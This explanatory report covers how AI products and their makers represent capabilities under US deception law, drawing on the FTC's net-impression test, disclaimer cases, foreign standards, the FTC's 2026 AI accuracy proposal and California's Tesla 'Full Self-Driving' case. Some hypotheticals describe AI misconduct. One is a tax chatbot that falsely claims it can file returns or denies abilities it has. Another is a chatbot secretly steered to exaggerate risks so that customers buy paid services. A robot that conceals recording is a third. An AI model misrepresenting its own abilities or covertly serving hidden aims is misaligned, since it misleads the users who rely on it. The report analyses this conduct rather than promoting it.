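# How AI systems and the companies that offer them represent what they can and cannot do

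## What AI products tell people about their abilities

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) products tell people what the products can do through advertisements, product names, screen design, warnings, contract terms and the text that the AI model produces. All of these can contain a capability claim, meaning any statement, name, image or design feature that tells people what a system can do or how reliably it does it. Users can seldom check such claims themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule, for example, usually does not know the rule and so cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading claims to consumers. It developed its rules on products such as mouthwash and cars, and the rules now also cover conversational software.

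Take an invented but ordinary case. A tax-software company offers its customers a chatbot and calls it Tax Expert. The company makes capability claims about it in at least six places:

- The name. "Expert" suggests the knowledge of a trained adviser.
- The advertisement. "Get your taxes right in minutes" promises speed and a correct result.
- The interface. An empty box with the words "Ask anything about your taxes" suggests that no tax question lies outside the product's range, and a paperclip button suggests that it can read documents.
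- The error notice. Small grey text under the box warns that AI can make mistakes.
- The terms of use. A clause states that the output is not tax advice and that customers rely on it at their own risk.
- The model's own answers. A customer asks whether the chatbot can file an amended return, and the reply is "Yes, I can do that for you." Manner counts too: a refund figure to the cent, with no hedge, suggests an exact calculation.

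Some of these messages contradict others. US law deals with this by considering the net impression, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from the whole presentation. An FTC statement in the Federal Register (2016) includes an advertisement's format in that impression.

Lawyers divide claims into express and implied ones. The FTC's advertising guidance for businesses illustrates the difference with an imaginary mouthwash. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim, because the advertisement states it outright. "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" literally claims only that the product kills germs, but a reasonable reader will conclude that it prevents colds. That conclusion is an implied claim, and the advertiser needs proof for it too. Most of what the company conveys about Tax Expert is implied, because a name or a text box is not an explicit statement. The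 FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) repeats the agency's position, from an earlier rule on cigarettes, that a product's "nature, appearance, or intended use" can create a false impression, which the seller must then correct. Style can influence users in a similar way. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites a study by Janson in which a name, a face and a sociable way of conversing raised users' trust in a chatbot.

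A product like this may involve two companies: a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which offers it to users in a product. One company may be both, as when a firm runs a chatbot on its own model. If the tax company rents its model, it is the deployer, and it chooses the name, the advertisement and the words on the screen. Both companies influence the answers. The developer's training gives the model its general habits of describing itself, and the deployer's instructions add to those habits or override them.

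### Four kinds of limit

Some of a model's limits come from missing information. Its training text ends at some date, so if Congress changed a deduction last month, Tax Expert may give the old rule in the same even tone as its other answers. It also lacks details of the customer's circumstances until the customer supplies them.

What an AI product can do also depends on which tools the deployer has connected to the model. A model may be able to explain how to amend a tax return but be unable to file one because it has no connection to the tax authority's systems. Similarly, the same model may be able to search the web, open an attachment or run a calculation in one product but not in another.

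Even with the right rule and the right tools, Tax Expert may get one sum in twenty wrong. The customer needs to know that error rate, or at least to see a stated confidence in each answer that matches its accuracy (researchers call this match calibration). The warning "AI can make mistakes" provides neither, because it is equally true of a product that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in a million.

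Finally, a chatbot has no legal or professional standing. It holds no licence to practise, cannot represent a customer in a dispute with the tax authority, and does not carry the professional duties of a licensed adviser. Better training would not change this, even if the model answered every question correctly.

Customers learn little about an AI product's other limits from a warning about one of them. For example, a customer who reads in the terms of use that the output is "not tax advice" learns that it doesn't have the standing of professional advice, but not whether its arithmetic is reliable.

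### Why limits are hard to state

A language model may handle a difficult question and then fail an easier one that looks much like it. People therefore can't safely judge a model's abilities the way they reasonably judge a human adviser's. An adviser who can explain a difficult inheritance question can almost certainly add up a column of figures.

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between types of questions. Suppose that nine in ten questions to Tax Expert concern simple returns, on which it is right 99% of the time, and the rest concern people who earned money in two states, on which it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%. The company can truthfully print "95% accurate," but a customer with income in two states will take that as the chance that her own answer is right, when the chance is 60%.

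Customers also use a single product for many purposes. They will use Tax Expert to draft letters to a landlord and to ask about divorce settlements, whatever the company intended. A list of limits that covered all these uses would be too long to read, and a short one tends to be only a general caution.

A description of a product's limits can become wrong within months if the developer replaces the model or the deployer connects a new tool. A new version may lose abilities as well as gain them. Companies may also describe the same product in many ways. *Deception by Design*, a law review article on proving deception in court, points out that one business may use thousands of micro-targeted versions of its advertisements, websites and apps, more than anyone could analyse for a lawsuit. A chatbot makes the analysis harder still because it can generate a new description of itself for every customer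 who asks.

### Truthfulness, honesty and deception

Three standards that people confuse in everyday talk give different results in cases like the 95% figure. A message is truthful if each sentence in it is true. It is honest if the people behind it do not try to create a false belief. It is legally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

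The claim "95% accurate" is truthful, but it is also dishonest if the marketing staff knew the figure for two-state returns and chose the average to hide it. If nobody at the company ever broke the numbers down, the claim is honest but may still be deceptive. A company that publishes a wrong figure from a test it had good reason to trust has been honest but untruthful.

A true statement can mislead by leaving something out. The FTC gives the example of a seller who advertises a collection of books without disclosing that they are abridged. A true statement can also mislead by changing the subject. *Robot Betrayal* (2020), by the philosopher John Danaher, discusses Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell's theory that a speaker deceives by breaking the expectations of a conversation for an ulterior purpose. One of their examples is paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth.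 A help page would be paltering if it answered "How often does Tax Expert get two-state returns wrong?" with "Our model has studied the entire tax code."

Deception in the legal sense does not require intent. The FTC's 1983 statement gives three elements: a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead; a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances; and materiality. Evidence of intent can still make a case easier to prove. If a seller meant to convey a certain meaning, the agency presumes that consumers who took that meaning were reasonable, and if the seller meant to imply a claim, the agency infers that the claim was material. The distinction between deception and intentional wrongdoing is central to *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021), by the advocacy group TechFreedom, which objects that the FTC wants to recover money for "unfair or deceptive" conduct,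 where Congress had set the higher bar of "dishonest or fraudulent".

Robot ethics has its own version of this dispute. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) argues that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, and focuses on the person who ends up with the false belief. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) also applies the word to human-like design that misleads "intentional[ly] or unintentional[ly]", but contradicts this by defining deception as a deliberate act. The mistake is easy to make because "deception" can mean either the wrong someone commits or the false belief that results.

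Judging whether a model's own answers are honest also means asking who is trying to tell the truth or mislead. Danaher thinks it makes sense to say that a robot has goals, but he expects that the ulterior goal behind its signals will often belong to its designers or manufacturers. He recommends asking whose motives the machine's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man courts a woman with letters that another man wrote.

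Understating an ability also misinforms people. Suppose Tax Expert can read scanned documents but replies that it cannot. The customer types in forty figures by hand and swaps two digits, or pays an accountant for work the product would have done. The company might gain from this if it also sells sessions with human advisers. The FTC defines a misrepresentation as a statement "contrary to fact", which does not distinguish understatement from overstatement. Information can also be material because it affects what people do after they have bought a product, as in the complaint the agency once brought against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. In principle, a false denial of an ability could therefore qualify as a material misrepresentation, although the familiar cases concern sellers who promised too much.

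EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022), a commentary on a law review article, treats the habit of rejecting algorithms for being imperfect, even where they outperform people, as a bias that leads to bad decisions. Its assertion that algorithms already beat people at a huge array of tasks is not evidence about any particular chatbot, but its recommendation to weigh the risk of using the machine against the risk of doing without it is sound. Customers can only do that if the company neither overstates nor understates what the machine can do.

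### How deception law came to cover machines

In 1938, Congress gave the FTC power over "unfair or deceptive" practices and kept the wording general, so the agency could regulate advertising in print, on radio, and later on television without a new statute. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2015) argued in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* that the FTC could also use this power to regulate robots, a term he extended to some automated software.

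Hartzog writes that people's ideas of what robots can do come largely from films and books, which leaves consumers "primed to believe" a seller. He describes a home robot's fundraising video, which simulated speech recognition the robot did not yet have. The company's chief executive conceded that the video was not an actual demonstration. Long-standing advertising law can deal with such a video. Hartzog also discusses "Wizard-of-Oz" arrangements, in which a hidden person operates a robot while the user believes it is acting by itself. He asks at what point this becomes a deceptive practice, and leaves the question open.

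The newer part of Hartzog's argument is that robots, unlike other goods, can make claims of their own. He calls the ones that lie "decepticons" and adds that many of them will break no law, because the law tolerates some sales talk from machines as it does from people. A machine that can sense context could also disclose a limit when it matters, whereas printed warnings reach the customer at the time of purchase, if at all. Hartzog suggests that the FTC may eventually need separate disclosure rules for products that are also their own advertising medium.

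Hartzog favours the FTC partly because its mandate is broad. Robots increasingly do things their makers did not foresee, and a general ban on deception can catch problems that a detailed code would miss. TechFreedom calls this broad standard "amorphous" and considers it fair to companies only if they get clear notice of what it forbids. Weaver (2019), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, reports general agreement that the statute covers AI. Hartzog and Danielle Citron, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Our Bots, Ourselves*, describe one FTC complaint as the first over bots "designed to actively deceive consumers." However, Hartzog notes that the FTC has no authority over non-profit organisations or common carriers.

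Writing from an ethical perspective, Danaher sorts robot deception into three types by what the false signal is about. External state deception misrepresents the world outside the machine, as when Tax Expert gives a wrong filing deadline to sell a rush service. Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the machine lacks, while hidden state deception conceals one that it has. His standard example of hidden state deception, taken from Margot Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera keeps recording.

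Danaher's most disputed thesis is that superficial state deception is usually not deception. He argues that we know other people's feelings only through their behaviour, so behaviour is also the best evidence available of a robot's feelings, and a robot that consistently acts like a friend gives us no reason to call the friendship fake. Critics such as Sherry Turkle reply that simulated feeling is never feeling. This dispute matters less for claims about capability, because Danaher requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent. Eyes painted on a robot do not show that it can see, so one has to check whether its gaze follows people or whether it can describe their clothes. Similarly, if a chatbot's reply is that it can file a tax return, the relevant behaviour includes whether a return ever reaches the tax authority. If none does, the claim was false by Danaher's own test, but the customer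 finds this out only after the deadline.

Danaher worries most about concealed abilities. When a machine acts as a companion or carer, he regards hiding an ability against the user's interests as a betrayal, because the user has been led to expect loyalty. A user's relationship with a tax chatbot is more like a market exchange, and Danaher would leave the duties in such relationships largely to contracts and user agreements. Consumer protection law is stricter with sellers. Under FTC guidance, advertisers may not use fine print to contradict what the rest of an advertisement conveys.

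## The net-impression test in consumer protection law

The rule that fine print cannot contradict the rest of an advertisement is part of a broader test for deception, which the FTC set out in its 1983 policy statement. The statement, a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee, summarises cases the agency and the courts had already decided. Two FTC commissioners dissented from it. Courts apply much the same test today, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed using it against AI companies that secretly steer their chatbots' answers.

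### The three elements

The first element of deception is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, and the FTC need not prove that any customer was actually misled. The agency considers the advertisement as a whole or, as a federal appeals court put it in 1963, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." The meaning of an express claim is established by its words. The agency can often work out the meaning of an implied claim from the advertisement itself, as when it found that the label on Listerine mouthwash implied protection against colds. Where the meaning is less plain, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. It once dismissed a complaint against a seller of craft goods in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers believed native Alaskans had made the unmarked goods by hand.

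Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold, so a company that sells a tax chatbot makes a capability claim even without advertising it. However, the FTC accepts that some omissions are lawful even where consumers would benefit from the missing information. What a seller must disclose depends on what it has led people to believe. Under this test, an AI company must therefore disclose the limits whose omission would make its claims misleading, but it has no general duty to publish everything it knows about its model's weaknesses.

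The second element is that the FTC judges a practice from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Its example of an unreasonable consumer is someone who believes all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and a practice that misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

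When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It takes into account that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated cure claims, and that doctors read drug advertisements with expert knowledge. The same sentence about a tax chatbot could be acceptable in a magazine for accountants but deceptive in a leaflet for people filing their first return.

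The third element is materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics, which include whether it works. Most statements about what an AI product can do concern its central characteristics. The agency says it will treat other implied claims with "special caution" and may look for evidence that they are material, such as a higher price for products with the advertised feature. It does not ask whether consumers' preferences are sensible. If customers want a human accountant to check a chatbot's answers, a false promise of such checks is material even if the checks would have changed nothing. The FTC also equates materiality with injury, so a customer who would have chosen differently has been injured even if she lost no money.

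### Headlines, fine print and late corrections

Accurate text lower down in an advertisement may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In one case, the advertiser's expert witness testified that a consumer would typically spend a few seconds at most on the disputed advertisements. Fine print is little more effective. In a case against the retailer Giant Food, the hearing examiner found that very few readers, if any, would bother to read the disclaimer, and the FTC agreed.

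Routine disclaimers fail even when people read them, if the seller then repeats the promise. Listerine's maker conceded that the product could not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them, and the FTC held that this did not correct the false message. A seller's other conduct can also cancel a disclosure. Contracts at Peacock Buick, a car dealer, correctly stated that customers did not have to buy credit life insurance to get a loan, but some salespeople talked customers into ignoring the warning. A chatbot that assures a customer its answer is correct may likewise cancel the notice under the text box saying that it can make mistakes.

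A seller that makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. The FTC applied this principle to encyclopaedia salespeople who came to the door posing as survey researchers. According to the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), the agency ordered them to present a card stating the purpose of the visit before they entered a home.

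A money-back guarantee does not excuse a false claim either, since returning a product takes time and money. However, the agency may consider an honoured guarantee when deciding whether to prosecute. By the same reasoning, a free trial would not excuse a false claim about a tax chatbot. The customer may not discover the mistake until the tax authority writes to her a year later.

### Puffery

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. It also generally does not pursue most subjective claims, such as how a product tastes, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand.

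Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC replied that, alongside the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would make people more inclined to believe the antenna was better than rival ones. The agency also treats a claim of expert opinion as a claim of fact, because people are generally entitled to rely on experts. "Expert answers to your tax questions" is therefore probably a factual claim, while "the friendliest tax help in town" is probably puffery.

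### Disclaimers in court

On disclaimers, lawyers most often cite *Removatron International Corp. v. FTC* (1989). Removatron sold beauty salons a machine that removed hair with radio-frequency energy, and advertised the results as permanent. Some of its advertisements qualified the promise. The federal appeals court in Boston ruled that a disclaimer protects an advertiser only if it is prominent and clear enough to change the apparent meaning of the claim and leave an accurate impression; a weaker one gives the reader contradictory messages.

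In the Ninth Circuit case *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the printed offers included every fact the customer needed. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet describes the scheme in *Misleading checks work* (2006). Subsidiaries of the company posted 4.4 million offers of internet access, each containing a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back explained that anyone who cashed the cheque was agreeing to pay monthly for internet service. More than 225,000 people and small businesses were soon paying, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on.

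The court held that a mailing can mislead through its net impression even if it contains truthful disclosures. Most recipients would have thought they were settling a small debt. The defendants argued that the FTC also had to prove that customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, but the court rejected this argument. A company accused of deception therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a careful customer would have read the back of the page. The defendants had to pay more than $17 million in redress.

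The most recent of the three cases concerns fuel cards, which businesses give to employees who drive company vehicles. In 2019 the FTC sued the card provider FleetCor, now called Corpay, over advertisements that promised savings on fuel and no set-up or transaction fees. FreightWaves' *FTC charges against fuel card provider Corpay held up on federal appeal* reports that the district court ruled for the agency in August 2022 without a trial, and that the appeal judges were unanimous. The Eleventh Circuit's *FTC v. Corpay, Inc* (2026), decided on 6 January, upheld nearly all of that ruling.

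The appeal judges agreed that the advertisements created misleading net impressions despite their fine print. Carlton Fields' *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear, Conspicuous Disclosure* quotes their view that the disclosures contained "vague, confusing, and arguably contradictory terms." Corpay's terms and conditions did not help its case, because they left out some fees, listed others in tiny type, and were very hard for customers to get.

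Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms FTC Injunction Requiring Express Informed Consent for Fees* reports that Corpay may not put material disclosures behind hyperlinks and must make disclosures on its screens unavoidable. The injunction binds only Corpay, but it is a useful guide to what a court considers adequate in a digital product. The judges set aside one advertising count against Corpay's chief executive because the FTC had too little evidence of what he knew.

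### When a disclaimer works

A disclaimer can work if readers are sure to see it. The FTC once cleared a contest promotion with a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text, which removed any false impression. A disclaimer can also work in small type if the point is minor. Litton, a maker of microwave ovens, advertised the results of a survey of independent service technicians. The FTC accepted a fine-print note that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand." It rejected another note, which disclosed that the survey covered only agencies Litton authorised, because that fact undermined the headline's description of who answered.

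Added wording can keep a bold slogan from being deceptive. The lender Beneficial advertised an "Instant Tax Refund" that was really a loan to customers who met its credit rules. The FTC banned the slogan, reasoning that no added words could make it honest. In 1976 a federal appeals court agreed that the advertisements had been deceptive but overturned the blanket ban because the agency had not properly considered whether a qualification would be enough.

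Some advertising formats are so misleading that a label cannot correct them. The FTC warned in 1967 that an advertisement might copy a news article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" would be meaningless. It later sued the operators of fake news sites that sold weight-loss pills, even though some of the sites had the word "Advertorial" in small print at the top.

### An advertisement for Tax Expert

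Suppose the company behind Tax Expert runs an ad for seasonal workers with the headline "Get your taxes right in minutes." Below the headline, the ad shows a fruit picker smiling at a phone and the text "Worked all over the country? No problem. The smartest tax help on the planet." At the bottom, in small grey type, is the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes. Not tax advice." As before, the chatbot is right on 99% of simple returns and 60% of returns with income from two states.

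Taken as a whole, the advertisement promises a correct return to people who have worked in several states. If a reasonable seasonal worker understood "right" to mean that the tax itself would be correct, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the word refers only to filling in the correct forms. "The smartest tax help on the planet" would be puffery on its own, but here it may reinforce the other claims, as "electronic miracle" did. Materiality is easy to show because the claims are express and concern whether the product works.

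The small print does not change this result. A fruit picker cannot tell from "AI can make mistakes" that the mistakes mostly affect people like him, and readers who notice the warning are left with a headline that conflicts with it. Under the reasoning in *Removatron*, the advertisement is deceptive.

A second version has the headline "Worked in one state? Get your tax return done in minutes." The next line, in type the same size, reads: "Worked in two? See an accountant. We get 4 in 10 of those returns wrong." Someone who only glances at it learns the main limit before spending time or money. The company could leave less important limits, such as a list of rare forms, in smaller type.

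This version would probably pass if the company has evidence for the accuracy it implies on one-state returns. But the FTC looks at the whole course of dealing, so an accurate advertisement may not protect the company if the chatbot later tells a two-state customer that it can handle her return. Moving the second line from the advertisement to the sign-up page would also be risky, because the customer would already have come to the page under a false impression.

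### Other countries

Consumer law elsewhere also considers the overall impression, but defines the consumer differently. The standard in the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect," with special provision for groups vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. Under the directive, even correct information can mislead through its overall presentation. In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, the EU's Court of Justice added that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's judgement.

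Canada's Supreme Court assumed a much less careful reader in *Richard v. Time* (2012), a case under Quebec's consumer protection statute. The publisher of *Time* magazine had sent Jean-Marc Richard a letter announcing in bold capitals that he had won US$833,337. Smaller type made this conditional on his holding the winning entry. The lower appeal court thought that a consumer of average intelligence and scepticism would have understood the condition. The Supreme Court held instead that the statute protects "credulous and inexperienced" people, whose general impression comes from a first reading. It awarded Richard $1,000 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages.

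In Australia, the internet provider TPG advertised unlimited broadband for $29.99 a month in large type. It disclosed less prominently that customers also had to rent a telephone line for another $30 a month. An appeal court largely excused this, partly because people know that companies often sell such services in bundles. In *ACCC v. TPG* (2013), the High Court sided with the consumer regulator and restored a $2 million penalty. It held that many people would absorb only the dominant message.

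The first Tax Expert advertisement would probably fail the test in all these places. Which reader the law assumes matters more for borderline designs. For example, if the company printed the two-state limit at half the size of the headline, the EU's circumspect consumer might notice it where Quebec's credulous one would not.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) addresses companies that, without disclosing it, make their AI systems pursue aims that users have not chosen and would not expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier AI initiatives, which largely concerned companies exaggerating what their AI could do. The FTC's main concern in the proposal is political. Its July announcement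 referred to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and criticised Colorado's AI law, which the agency accuses of coercing companies into altering their models' output. President Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to address such state laws.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, so consumers expect answers that serve their own goals. A company that secretly gives its system other goals is likely to mislead them, and the deception is material because they may pay for and rely on answers that are worse by design. The FTC concedes that a system may balance accuracy against aims such as brevity, and that users may ask for inaccurate output, as in fiction (Spencer Fane, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*).

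A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it is doing. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy office from 2018 to 2021, gives the most detailed analysis of the standard in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). A disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate, and the further a product departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be. A one-time notice is also inadequate, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the agency's sample disclosure, that a system is designed to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect." This is a poor model because, like "AI can make mistakes," it is too vague. Users would still not know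 which objectives the company had in mind.

In a footnote, the FTC separates steering from hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that models produce because of technical limits. The agency also reaffirms that ordinary deception law covers false claims about AI performance, including overstated reliability. If Tax Expert gets a two-state return wrong, the error alone is not deceptive, but advertising such returns as "no problem" is deceptive under the existing rules. The new theory would apply if the company secretly trained the chatbot to exaggerate tax risks so that customers would book its human advisers.

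The proposal does not appear to have become final. Comments closed on 31 July 2026. On 2 October, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reviewed the agency's recent positions on AI and mentioned no final version. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that policy statements are in any case the least binding form of FTC guidance.

### Objections to the proposal

Sayyed accepts that secret steering can be deceptive but thinks the FTC has skipped the steps its own 1983 statement requires. The agency infers a single industry-wide promise from different companies' slogans, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket." He regards much of this as puffery. If the FTC believes consumers take a specific promise from such phrases, he argues, it should show this for each company with surveys or testimony. He is right about "thinking partner,"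 which promises nothing anyone could check. "Like an expert in your pocket" is harder to dismiss as puffery, given how the FTC treats claims of expertise.

The agency's main evidence about consumers is a figure from a *Forbes* article: more than 90% of the time, they accept AI answers without checking them. As Sayyed observes, this shows that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the system's training. They might well expect a chatbot to weigh accuracy against safety and legality.

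Sayyed also questions whether "accuracy" has a clear meaning outside factual queries. Someone who asks for advice about a marriage can get many defensible answers, and the FTC has no way to find the best one. He adds that the 1983 statement advises restraint with products that are cheap, often bought and easy to judge, which he thinks describes many AI services. That argument is weak for a tax chatbot, which may be cheap and often used, because people who need one usually can't easily judge its answers.

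The free-speech objection is that the government would be using deception law to control what chatbots say. Keith Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the agency identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court rulings, including one that gave video games full constitutional protection as speech. In their joint *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three advocacy groups object to viewpoint-based restraints and compelled disclaimers. Sayyed finds the FTC's choice of examples revealing. The agency objects to hidden aims such as "equity" but exempts certain refusals and cybersecurity limits, although these can frustrate a user's request just as much. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training an AI model is protected expression.

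The ACLU (2026) objects that the proposal would penalise companies for obeying state anti-discrimination laws. The FTC maintains that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Sayyed sees no conflict, because a company could follow the state's rules and tell its customers so.

The best answer to the critics is a narrower rule, most of which is in Sayyed's recommended revisions. Deception is a mismatch between what a company tells its customers and what its product does, so a company could design its chatbot however it liked as long as it described the design truthfully, in its own words. The FTC would treat all hidden aims alike, whatever their politics, and would consider only facts that a court can check, such as whether the system consulted the sources it named. Free-speech law leaves room for such a rule because the Supreme Court still counts fraud among the kinds of speech that governments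 may restrict.

The FTC has a precedent for a rule against hidden commercial steering. Its staff advised search engines in 2002 that users expect results in order of relevance, and the agency agrees that hiding paid placement deceives them. Proving that an advertiser paid for a position doesn't require deciding which result is best. Training instructions and sales records could similarly prove that an AI tax service secretly steered customers towards paid advisers. Hidden ideology would be harder to prove, because the parties would first have to agree on what a neutral answer looks like.

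This dispute does little to help companies that state their product's limits only in the terms of use. Even Sayyed, who wants most of the proposal rewritten, thinks its treatment of buried disclaimers follows the 1983 statement.

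## Product names, advertisements and demonstrations

People usually meet a product's name before they read anything else about it. Friends, journalists and search engines repeat the name without the warnings that the company prints elsewhere. A name like Tax Expert implies expertise, and many people will hear it without hearing that the product gets some returns wrong. A video also makes implied claims, because viewers assume that the product really did what they are watching, at that speed and without hidden help, and that it would do the same for them.

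Tesla sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The software can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. In December 2025, after a long case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, decided that Tesla's use of both names had broken state law.

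### California's case against Tesla

The DMV began investigating in 2021 and, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023. The DMV objected to the two names and to a sentence on Tesla's website describing a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November.

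Tesla relied heavily on its warnings. Its lawyer told the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The DMV argued that such a disclaimer contradicts the name and does not correct it, as The Drive reported when the dispute became public. Cox found both names misleading despite the warnings but treated them differently.

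Tesla had long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to the system in an aircraft, which still needs a pilot. Cox, quoted in Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, accepted that the word was not "unambiguously false" but found that a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car does not need the driver's constant, undivided attention. In her view, Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some deniability. Her reasoning resembles the FTC's rule on advertisements with two reasonable meanings.

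She was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual." Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would believe the name literally, which is close to a puffery defence. But Tesla was charging $15,000 for the package in late 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a 'failure' — but not fraud* (2022). That price weakens the defence, because people who pay that much for a feature have good reason to think its name describes it.

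Tesla also argued at a hearing in June 2024 that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Cox refused to dismiss the case because the DMV had not yet had a chance to present its evidence. In her later decision, she rejected Tesla's similar defence that its website text was a statement of future intent. The text was in the present tense, and other wording on the site suggested that only "legal reasons" held the cars back.

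The word "capability" is ambiguous because a car can have suitable cameras and computers before anyone has written software good enough to use them. But a buyer who reads it as a promise about the future takes the name seriously, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's other argument that no reasonable person would take it seriously.

Tesla also argued in its defence that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). InsideEVs reports that the DMV had looked into the name "Autopilot" in 2014 without acting, and had left a ban on the term "self-driving" out of its draft regulations. Tesla took this as implied approval. The argument did not prevent a finding against the company. A regulator's delay may be a reason for a milder penalty, but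 it does not change what a buyer understands by the name.

Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she replied that without such a threat she had no reason to expect the company to stop. She thought changing the wording would not be a great burden, since Tesla had already changed it so often. She decided against ordering refunds because the case had not established any measurable financial loss.

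On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, which would have closed Tesla's Californian factory for a month, and gave the company 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* reports that Tesla had by then discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

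Tesla has nevertheless asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, according to *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that one of Tesla's arguments is that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* quotes Tesla's earlier complaint that "not one single customer came forward". This would be no defence under the FTC's test, which only requires that a practice be likely to mislead, but the Californian court will apply state law. Besides the names themselves, Cox considered surveys of what people believed after seeing Tesla's marketing.

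### What happened to "Full Self-Driving"

Cox criticised the name "Full Self-Driving" more severely than "Autopilot", but only "Full Self-Driving" is still in use in the United States. The order required Tesla to act only on "Autopilot" (Stumpf, 2025, *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California*). Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the change.

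Unlike a footnote, the word "Supervised" in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" appears wherever the full name is printed. But people drop it in conversation, and it contradicts the words before it, because a car that needs supervision does not fully drive itself. Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026 but stated that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

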